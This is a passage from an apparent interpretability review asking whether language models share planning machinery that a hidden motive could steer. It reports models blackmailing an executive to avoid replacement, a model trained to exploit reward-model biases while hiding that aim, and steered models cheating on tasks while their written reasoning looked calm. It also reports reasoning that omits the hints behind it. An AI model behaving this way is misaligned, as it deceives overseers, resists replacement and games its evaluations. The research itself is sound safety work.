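In the France experiment, Claude uses the same representation to recall a capital and a language, but separate circuits could still recall each fact, as long as both can read that representation. Planning could work the same way. One procedure might choose a rhyme and write it to the J-space, and another might read it there and pick words that lead up to it. A third might read a planned noun from the J-space to choose an English article. Each procedure would be narrow, but they could exchange goals and results, as the steps of the arithmetic problem do.

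A general planner would also need to search among options, using the same machinery for a couplet as for a piece of code. The J-space can hold a few options, but no experiment found an evaluation attached to each option or a common step that compares them. The lens would also have difficulty showing a plan's structure. It gives a list of separate words, so a reading that contains a goal, an obstacle and an action does not show which is which. It can also miss concepts that take more than one token to write, although the researchers developed a variant that handles many of these.

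These results are compatible with the distinct planning circuits in small models. A workspace would supply a shared representation of a planned noun, and the step from the noun to its article could still be task-specific. Gemma2 9B's use of different attention heads for rhymes and for answers is harder to reconcile with a shared workspace, but Gemma may have a weaker workspace than Claude, or none.

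The methods are also biased in opposite directions. Feature splitting in transcoders can make tasks look more separate than they are. The Jacobian lens averages over many contexts, so it finds directions that have a similar effect everywhere and would miss a representation that a model uses for only one kind of planning. This bias affects the swaps and ablations less than the lens readings, and they are good evidence that Claude has a common store for intermediate results.

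Gurnee and colleagues switched off the heads that distribute J-space contents and measured the effect on reports of inserted concepts and on descriptions of experience. They have not yet tested the effect on the planning tasks involving couplets and articles. If switching off the heads damaged performance on both, but not on similar tasks without planning, that would suggest that Claude uses a common channel for its plans.

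## Planning written out as reasoning text

A single forward pass can do only limited computation, so developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These chains often contain explicit plans, such as deciding to convert a number to decimal before counting its binary digits. Researchers can read, delete and replace these plans, which makes them easier to study in some ways than silent planning.

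### Why long plans go into the text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within a forward pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a model computes a result in a late layer and needs it for a step that an early layer performs, it has to write a token that carries the result. The next pass then runs the same layers again from the first, with that token as part of its input.

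Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument precise. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computing steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, that a system can complete between two points that people can read. For a standard transformer it grows as

depth = O(L · (log T + log D)),

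where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the length of the residual-stream vector. For Gemma 3 27B they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 steps at the maximum text length, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. Writing removes this limit because steps can continue from one pass to the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with n written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of n logic gates can solve.

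These results describe what a transformer could compute in principle, and each of the 11,662 steps is as small as adding two numbers. Trained models plan much less far ahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested silent planning in *The Depth Ceiling* using star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre. Given a list of the connections and the end point of one branch, the model has to name the first point on that branch. The branches all look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the route.

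A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to do this for routes of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. These figures are generous because a model passes a given route length if it does detectably better than chance with any one number of branches. Models trained to write out the route solved graphs of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

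These models probably have enough layers to plan more than five or seven steps. Saparov and colleagues' small networks, trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs, handled at least 15 steps in one pass. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble discovering a silent strategy when training rewards only the final answer. Written reasoning avoids this difficulty because the model can be trained on each step.

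The same gap appears on more varied tasks. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff prevented 14 models from reasoning in text on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, with wide uncertainty. They attribute most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. They regard three minutes as a lower bound, since reasoning models may do badly when forced to answer at once.

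Models also seem to plan little of a chain of thought before they write it. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained small adapters to predict later tokens, the final answer and the length of the reasoning from activations recorded as the models reasoned. Across 12 datasets from different domains, it found that the models looked only a short way ahead.

### Steering the habits of a reasoning model

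If a model uses the same mechanisms for written planning in unrelated subjects, an intervention that changes how it reasons about one subject should change how it reasons about others in the same way. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested such interventions on distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the chains of thought of its reasoning model R1. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 chains of thought by type, including backtracking (abandoning an approach and trying another), expressing uncertainty, and testing an idea on an example.

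For each type, they took the model's average activation on those sentences and on the token just before them, then subtracted its overall average activation. They added or subtracted the resulting vector on 50 new tasks. In three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, adding the vector made the behaviour more common and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

The tasks covered ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial and verbal puzzles, causal reasoning and open-ended creative problems. One backtracking vector worked on the mixture, which suggests that a model doesn't need a separate backtracking mechanism for each subject. But the main results pool the categories, so a vector that worked in only some of them could produce the same average. None of the labels covered making a plan, and backtracking, which a model does when a plan fails, is only part of planning.

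Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of the backtracking vector. They ran the same chains of thought through a distilled model and through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek started from, and computed a vector from each. They used activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

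The vector from the base model made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something that distillation later connected to backtracking. The vector does not directly promote the word "wait", so it seems to encode something more abstract.

This experiment covered one pair of models and 300 prompts in ten categories, again without results for each category. The direction was also active in much text where no backtracking followed. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though less than the vector did. Ward and colleagues treat the result as an existence proof and expect that several such directions work together.

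### Learning when to use a reasoning step

In a second paper, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn a base model into a reasoning model by steering alone:

1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on a reasoning model's sentences, so that each of its 5 to 15 features picks out one type of reasoning step.
2. For each type, they trained a vector that makes the base model produce that type of step.
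3. They ran the two models side by side, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, they added the vector for the type of step that was most active in the reasoning model.

They measured how much of the gap between the two models this hybrid closed:

recovery = (H − B) / (R − B),

where B, H and R are the accuracies of the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, solved 69.5 per cent of a set of school word problems. The hybrid solved 95.5 per cent and the reasoning model 97.2 per cent, a recovery of about 94 per cent.

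Average recovery was roughly 76 per cent for four models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, although the hybrids steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Recovery fell to between 20 and 28 per cent when the researchers steered with a randomly chosen type of step, and random directions made the base model perform worse than no steering did. For distilled models, recovery was only about 10 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation also teaches new ones. Recovery was close to zero or negative for the pair of models that Ward and colleagues had studied, which fits their finding that no vector made that base model backtrack.

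But deciding when to set a subgoal or give up on an approach is a large part of planning well, and in the hybrid the reasoning model made those decisions. The result therefore attributes the gain from reinforcement learning to the choice of steps, but doesn't explain how the model chooses them. All three benchmarks were also mathematical. The researchers identified the types of step using questions from many subjects, but the types were still biased towards mathematics, which the researchers say made other subjects hard to test. So the study can't show whether a model that has learned when to backtrack in algebra also knows when to do so in a legal argument.

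### Which sentences steer the rest

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked which sentences in a chain of thought determine where it ends up. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a distilled model with 14 billion parameters solves some of the time, and one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again just before it. They then compared the final answers:

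importance(S) = D(answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They counted a replacement only if it had a different meaning from the original.

Sentences that make a plan or express doubt, including backtracking, mattered more than sentences that recall a fact or calculate. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, had suggested that calculations matter most. That method underrates plans because the model has to answer before it has written the calculations that follow from them.

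In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It begins with a shortcut that gives 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer declines over several sentences. The chance rises sharply when the model plans to convert the number to decimal first. Later it gets 19, identifies the conflict with 20 and works out that the shortcut had counted a leading zero.

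The researchers also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly those that plan, express doubt or check a result. Switching off 512 of these heads, over a quarter of the total, cut accuracy from 64 to 28 per cent. Switching off other heads in the same layers cut it to 37 per cent, so the heads they found are only somewhat specialised. The researchers saw the same pattern of important sentences in a second distilled model, but they tested it on the same mathematics problems.

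In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a blackmail scenario like the one Gurnee and colleagues staged for Claude. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Because a model often repeats an idea after the researchers remove it, they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. Sentences that planned the blackmail again had a relatively large effect on the outcome, but sentences about the model's own survival had almost none, so the survival sentences seem to be rationalisations.

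Planning sentences thus guide what follows in two unrelated settings, mathematics and blackmail. This does not show that the same internal components write the plans or carry them out in both.

### Transfer to other subjects, agents and social tasks

Several studies from 2026 train or steer a model on one subject and test it on another:

- **From mathematics to logic and code.** *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) fitted a steering vector on mathematics, and it also improved scores on logic questions and programming in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
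- **From mathematics to science.** *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a separate controller on mathematical reasoning to guide a model through phases of thought. It raised accuracy on difficult science questions by up to 11.9 points.
- **From social games to mathematics.** *MARO* (2026) trained models through social interaction and found gains of typically 2.5 to 3.3 points in mathematics and in following instructions. Complex social settings helped more than simple ones.
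- **Between agentic tasks.** *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports the transfer in its title and accounts for it in terms of the model's behaviour.

The first of these intervenes on activations, and the others mainly compare scores, which can improve for reasons that have little to do with a shared planner. For example, models' wrong attempts run much longer than their right ones in many subjects, and the science gains came largely from cutting such attempts short. A controller that does this would help in all of those subjects.

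Training in one subject can also lower accuracy in another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on science lowered accuracy in logic, whether it came before or after the logic training. Training on both together made the drop smaller.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction that controls whether a model calls an external tool, and it transfers across tools and domains. This is a shared mechanism for deciding whether to act, which is much simpler than planning a series of actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded plans of several moves from the activations of a model navigating a grid towards a goal. After the model reasoned in text, its activations contained less information about the grid's layout and more about the next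 move. This would be expected if the model had done some of its planning in the text, but the study covers only one kind of task.

None of these studies switches off the components behind written planning in one subject to see whether planning in another gets worse.

### Whether the written plan drives the answer

A model might settle on an answer internally and then write a plan that appears to lead to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has done something similar, working backwards from an answer that a user suggested. If this were common, the mechanisms that matter for planning would be the internal ones, even when the model writes out a plan.

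A transformer's activations depend only on the preceding text, so a long plan can't persist unless the model can reconstruct it from that text. When two continuations of the same text begin with different sentences and reliably lead to different answers, the sentences must have caused the difference. The results on planning sentences are therefore good evidence that the text has a causal role, but they leave open whether a sentence affects the answer through its literal meaning.

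Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as that a professor favours option B, and collected 40 chains of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied growing portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The text therefore carried the hint's influence without mentioning it, through many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the word "wait" appeared 30 per cent less often with the hint than without it.

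Edits to the text also change behaviour, but the size of the effect depends on where the new words come from. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences that they wrote by hand or took from other chains of thought had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Earlier experiments that inserted handwritten text may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on their reasoning.

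*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting a chain of thought with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led some models to backtrack and check their work more, and raised their scores in mathematics. Neither word states a plan, so part of the reasoning text's influence comes from the style of reasoning it triggers.

### A plan in words can have any goal

If a model can plan in writing, the argument about motivations may not require a shared mechanism for silent planning. A circuit that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming can't help a model deceive someone, but a written sentence can state any goal the model has words for. The model turns that sentence into a next step with the same ability to read and continue text that it uses everywhere. So a model might plan for unfamiliar goals by writing a goal down, breaking it into parts and checking its progress, even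 if its silent planning relies entirely on task-specific heuristics.

The evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that models have a general way of writing plans. The vectors for backtracking worked on a mixture of subjects, and planning sentences mattered in both mathematics and blackmail tasks. But the most detailed work on what reasoning training adds covers only mathematics, and most of the mechanistic experiments used distilled models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Some of the similarity across tasks may also be limited to an outline. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) examined 3,376 chains of thought from two models on four coding tasks. All four tasks shared a broad pattern of understanding the problem and then acting, but each also had its own pattern. Even with a general way of writing plans, models would still need narrower skills to carry out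 each step.

People can also monitor a written plan more easily than an unwritten one, although the unmentioned hints show that the text may omit the motive behind the plan. This advantage depends on the design of current models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that in a recurrent language model, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Such a model could carry out long plans without writing them down, and any generality that planning has in text might then move into the model's activations.

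## Whether any motivation could direct the planning machinery

A model can state any goal in a written plan, but it also does some of its planning in its activations. The third premise of the argument about motivations is that a motivation can set the goal of this internal planning. That could be false even if the model used one planner for every task. Alignment researchers have argued about this premise since at least 2022, mostly without experiments. Two case studies by Lindsey and colleagues come closest to testing it.

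### A search procedure that takes its goal as an input

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, describes a process that takes any of a fairly wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. He argues that people have such a process. His example is someone he knows whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party, and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This person did most of these tasks only once, with decent results.

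Wentworth calls this kind of process retargetable, because anyone who can pass it a different goal can point it at a different problem. Route-finding programs work this way. The standard algorithm, A*, gives each place n that it reaches the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n, G),

where g(n) is the distance travelled so far, G is the destination and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program continues from whichever place has the lowest score. To plan a different trip, the user changes G and leaves the rest alone.

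The estimate h is a heuristic, and without a good one the program wastes time on hopeless routes. If h worked for only one destination, changing G would be of little use. Wentworth gives two reasons to think that heuristics can serve many goals:

- A system can generate heuristics as it needs them. It ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide. In a maze without walls the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a usable estimate for any start and end point.
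- Many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. A person who is short of time does well to find a free slot in the calendar first, whether the plan is a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema.

He also expects training to produce this kind of search, because training tends to favour compact solutions, and when problems vary widely, a few general parts take up less room than many specialised ones. Search breaks a problem into subproblems, such as getting from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the way to Seattle. A compact searcher would solve these by calling itself with new goals, which it can do only if its goal can be replaced.

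Replying to Wentworth, Ivan Vendrov accepted the point about generating heuristics but rejected the argument from compactness. He thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks. This matters for language models because a transformer would need a second copy of the search in its later layers to work on a subproblem within a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning does not need the second copy.

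### Replacing the goal on purpose

Wentworth wanted to use this property to make AI safe. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he assumes that an AI has a retargetable search process and an internal concept of something its developers would want it to aim for, such as what the user intends. Researchers would then find both and set the concept as the goal of the search.

Retargetable search would let developers give a model a good goal, but it would also let a stray motive direct the model's planning, so the same evidence bears on both. Wentworth admits that his assumptions could fail, but adds that if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, a system without it might not be very dangerous. He also says that retargeting the search isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*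 (2024) argues that even if a model has concepts of what people care about, they could be very fuzzy.

Fuzzy concepts seem to be a bigger obstacle for developers than for a motive that arose in training. Developers have to find a concept that matches what they want, whereas the motive is already made of the model's own concepts and can have an effect without anyone identifying it.

### Whether a new goal needs new heuristics

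Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that trained models would contain much retargetable search. One argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the skill lies in generating those plans, and changing the goal might not change which plans the model generates.

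Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If someone instead wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run. But the heuristics that judge whether a move is likely to win would be useless, and someone would probably have to recompute its table of solved endgames from scratch.

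Wentworth answered with the maze example, but it helped more when the first commenter distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a search for a single fixed goal, and training is likely to fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the other, search is a subroutine that the rest of the system calls to solve one problem after another. Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, and he proposed changing only the goal of the outermost call, so that the search could still set its own subgoals. The commenter agreed that a trained model could have this design, but still expected models to depend mainly on skills tuned to their training domains.

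The commenter also did not think that someone with perfect tools for reading and editing a human brain could easily retarget an adult's search. Wentworth thought it was possible, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He conceded that most people don't use their search process much and mostly rely on solutions they already have.

The game-playing networks look more like the fixed-goal design. Training favors a replaceable goal more strongly in language models, because their goal changes from prompt to prompt.

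If the critics are right about efficiency, a motive that directed a model's planner would not be able to use all of the model's skill. It could use the most when its goal resembled the goals that training rewarded. The Redwood Research post describes a motive to appear successful, which is close to what training rewards in many tasks, so heuristics tuned for those tasks should work well for it. A motive that training never rewarded, such as collecting some arbitrary object, would have to rely on more general and probably weaker methods.

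### Networks as collections of heuristics

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes neural networks in a way that seems to leave no room for a replaceable goal. Its author proposes that a network's computation consists of many simple local functions, such as lookups and if-then rules, whose outputs feed into later layers. For example, one heuristic might write "professional basketball player" into the residual stream whenever it detects Michael Jordan. The author guesses that a single forward pass might use between a thousand and a million of these heuristics. On this view, a network handles new situations by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

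The author does not claim that the heuristics have goals built into them, and says that a language model might search or plan using heuristics. The closest the author comes to that claim is quoting Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, who had written four years earlier that systems trained by reinforcement learning look like a grab bag of heuristics that correlate with high reward. Shah expected the heuristics to become more general as systems improve, but not to separate naturally into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure. If he is right, there is no single goal to replace. A motive could still affect what such a model does, for instance by making some heuristics more active, but it could not redirect all of them at once.

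The author admits that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, since enough heuristics can describe any computation. A more testable version claims that people could understand a network once researchers had broken it down into heuristics. A commenter objected that a computer as a whole is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand.

Another commenter cited tests in which GPT-4 had to decode text whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The model was unusually good at a shift of 13, which is common in its training data, as one would expect if it had memorised a rule. It also did better on small shifts than on large ones, which suggests that it was moving the letters step by step. The author replied that a heuristic for moving a letter one place, combined with a limited ability to repeat it, would give the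 same result.

Whether a motive could use the planner is a separate question from this dispute about what to call a heuristic. In the Sokoban network, the weights that extend routes are simple local rules that together carry out a search. A network made entirely of such rules could still take its goal from a representation that can be replaced, and the goal could be fixed even in a network with an elegant search algorithm.

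### Four conditions for a motive to use a planner

If unrelated tasks do share planning machinery, four more conditions have to hold before any motive can use it:

- Separate goal: the model represents the goal apart from the procedure, so that replacing the goal redirects the procedure.
- Access: the motive can write to that representation.
- Timing: the motive is active when the planning happens.
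- Strength: the procedure can handle the plan that the motive calls for.

Each of the four conditions can fail while the others hold. A planner might have a replaceable goal that only the task in the prompt can set, so a lasting motive could not change it. A motive that is active only in conversations about the model's own training would have no effect on a plan for a piece of software. A motive that needs a twenty-step plan gains little from silent planning that reaches only about five or seven steps. Even when all four conditions hold, another tendency can override the plan, as Leela's preference for safe moves does in chess.

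In the "rabbit" and "green" injections, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually ended its line with whichever word the researchers put at the newline, so the goal could be changed, at least on the scale of a line of verse. But the researchers put the word there, so the experiment does not test whether a motive could have done so. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that planning features in Qwen-3, like those in Claude, seem to represent the planned word in general, and not only when the model is planning. Anything in the model that activates the ordinary feature for a word at the right position, including a motive, might therefore easily set that word as the goal.

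### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another experiment, the goal came from the user. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

In the attribution graph, this number comes from the hint. Features for the suggested 4 combine with features for the multiplication by 5, which the model takes partly from the prompt and partly from its own earlier text. They activate features for dividing by 5, and these lead to 0.8. The model in effect solved

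5 × c = 4, so c = 0.8,

and presented c as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8.

When the model got a similar problem without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it does not have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it computed the root and kept the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one, though with some second-guessing. So the hint controlled the working only when the model had no way to calculate the answer.

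Lindsey and colleagues also changed the suggested answer, and on the cosine problem the model consistently wrote working that led to the new suggestion. This is good evidence that the goal is separate from the procedure, because the same backward procedure worked toward different targets. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had left the prompt alone and replaced the internal features for 4 with those for another number, as they did with Texas and California.

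This case is weakest on the access condition. The hint clearly reached the calculation, but the researchers could not show why the model used it. Attention heads have to bring the 4 forward from the prompt, and the attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain why the heads attended to it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy, or to using hints, might be responsible. If so, a motive to agree with the user would have set the goal. But the model might instead rely on the hint because stated answers in its training text are usually correct, in which case no motive would be involved.

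The target is active when the model writes the intermediate value, so the timing condition holds. As for strength, the plan involves a single division.

### When the influence of a hint begins

Lindsey and colleagues call their example somewhat artificial, and it leaves open how early a hint starts to shape a model's reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied this in Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They took questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks and compared each model's answer with and without a hint. The hint took one of three forms:

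- a remark that an expert had chosen a particular option;
- an earlier reply, inserted as if the model had written it, that already gave an answer;
- a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct.

A response counted as motivated if the model switched to the suggested option. The inserted reply produced the most switches and the tag the fewest. The models followed hints least on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions, which fits Haiku's behaviour on the square root and the cosine.

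Mirtaheri and Belkin then looked only at chains of thought that did not mention the hint. A probe on the activations from before the model had written anything predicted the switches about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. So the activations contain signs of a coming rationalisation before the written reasoning starts.

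However, the probe may have detected something other than a motive. Models seem to follow hints more readily when they are unsure, so a probe that detected uncertainty about the question would also predict many of the switches. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes did identify the suggested option from activations at the end of the reasoning, with more than 86 per cent accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had not followed the hint. A target can therefore be present in the activations without determining the answer.

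These probes were accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and accurate again towards the end. If this reflects what the model represents, a goal doesn't have to stay active throughout a chain of thought to influence the conclusion. The model could read the hint from the prompt at the start and again near the end. This makes the timing condition easier to meet for a goal stated in the prompt. If a motive exists only in the weights, the model has no such text to reread, so something in the context would have to reactivate the motive.

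### A model with a hidden aim

The model that Marks and colleagues trained to please reward models has a motive of this kind. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models' biases, such as favouring responses that add chocolate to recipes. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these biases but not others, and penalised it for mentioning the biases so that it would keep its aim secret.

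During this training, the model also became more likely to exploit reward-model biases it had only read about. One such bias favours poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Nobody trained the model to write such verses, but it eventually added them to about 85 per cent of its answers to one simple request for a poem. This suggests that the model has a general strategy of pleasing the reward model, not just a set of memorised tricks.

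Lindsey and colleagues looked for this strategy inside the model using a transcoder trained without examples of the biased behaviour or any text in dialogue format. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, is active almost only when the text mentions the Oxford study or the biases. It was active on all 100 short questions and statements they tested in the format of a conversation with an assistant. Without that format, it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features were each active on 19 to 100 per cent of the dialogues and on at most 3 per cent of the texts without the format.

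This is the clearest evidence that a motive can meet the timing condition. In this model, any conversation was enough to activate features related to the aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in such a model's J-space in much the same way.

### What the aim controls

Lindsey and colleagues traced four biased behaviours and suppressed the bias features in each:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Without suppression | With suppression |
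|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | About 48 per cent probability | About 12 per cent |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime | No | 42 per cent of 50 samples | 6 per cent |
| Telling the same user to vote | Yes | 56 per cent of 50 samples | 0 per cent |
| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | The model's answer | "Vegetables" |

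The question about law schools prompted two of these behaviours. In the graphs for the poem and the law school question, the bias features combine with features for the subject (poetry or law) to activate features for adding something to an answer that seemed finished. These lead to openings such as "And now" or "Remember". The same bias features thus contribute to several behaviours, and the subject of the conversation determines which one appears.

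By contrast, the bias features only weakly promote the chocolate answer. Most of the push comes from features, such as those for herbs, that are active in recipes unrelated to chocolate and now promote "chocolate" directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training created a hard-wired habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe, alongside the general route through the bias features. This one behaviour therefore comes partly from a motive that works through shared features, but mostly from a habit that largely bypasses them.

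The advice to vote disappeared when the researchers suppressed the bias features, even though training had also rewarded that advice directly and so could have strengthened a short path from the subject to the response. The model may have learned to give this advice in conversations about politics, so a conversation about law schools would not trigger the habit. A habit can therefore keep producing a behaviour after its original motive is gone, but perhaps only in settings like those where the model learned it.

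The results meet part of the access condition, since features related to the motive reach the machinery that selects what to write next. They don't show that the motive sets the goal of a plan. In each example, the bias features trigger a familiar response where that response begins. The advice and the verse about the poem come after the model has answered the question, and the soup answer is a single word, so none of them required the model to prepare earlier words for a later one. The documents had also described what reward models like, so the model had to recall which bias fits the subject, which is simpler than working out how to please a reward model.

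It also isn't certain that the bias features represent a goal, since they might represent knowledge about biases that the model learned to use in training. Suppressing them would reduce the biased behaviour in either case. To test the separate-goal condition, researchers could replace these features with features for a different aim, such as pleasing a teacher with known preferences, and check whether the model's outputs start to fit those preferences. To test the effect on planning, they could ask the model for couplets and check whether the bias features change which word it plans at the newline.

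### Steering emotions and counting blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports experiments that alter representations of emotions in Claude and directly measure the effect on its strategic behaviour. According to the trade news site CMOtech, the researchers used a blackmail scenario much like the one Gurnee and colleagues staged, in which the executive is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time in such scenarios. Steering it with a vector for "desperate" increased the rate, and steering it with a vector for "calm" reduced it.

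The "desperate" pattern first appeared while the model read desperate emails from other characters. Later, when the model was deciding what to do, the same pattern came to represent the model's own situation and could therefore affect its choice.

The same two vectors changed how often the model cheated on tasks to score well. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, stronger "desperate" steering sometimes made the model cheat while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical. Reducing the "calm" vector produced text full of outbursts in capital letters. So an internal state can influence the model's behavior whether or not it leaves traces in the reasoning that a monitor would read.

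These experiments come closer to the original worry than the poem and soup examples, because blackmail involves a goal, a victim and a threat. But the emotion does not supply the goal. The scenario already gives the model a reason to avoid replacement and a means of doing so, and "desperate" does not specify an outcome. Steering may have changed how willing the model was to carry out a plan it could have formed anyway. That would resemble the effect of deleting the words for artificial situations from the J-space, which also made blackmail more common. The reported rates measure how often the model blackmailed someone, so we can't tell from them whether steering affected the goal, the plan or the decision to carry it out.

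The table sets the four cases against the conditions.

| Case | Separate goal | Access | Timing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected rhyme words | Met: the line usually ends with the new word | Untested: researchers supplied the word | Met at the newline | One line of verse |
| Suggested answer to the cosine problem | Mostly met: a new hint changes the working | Unclear: the graphs can't show why the model used the hint | Met at the intermediate step | One division |
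| Hidden aim of pleasing reward models | Untested: nobody replaced the aim | Met for triggering responses, untested for planning | Met in all 100 dialogues | Untested: short additions and one-word answers |
| Steering with "desperate" and "calm" | Untested: an emotion does not specify a goal | Unclear: conduct changed, but by an unknown route | Met while the model decides | The model can carry out blackmail, but the results do not show how it plans it |
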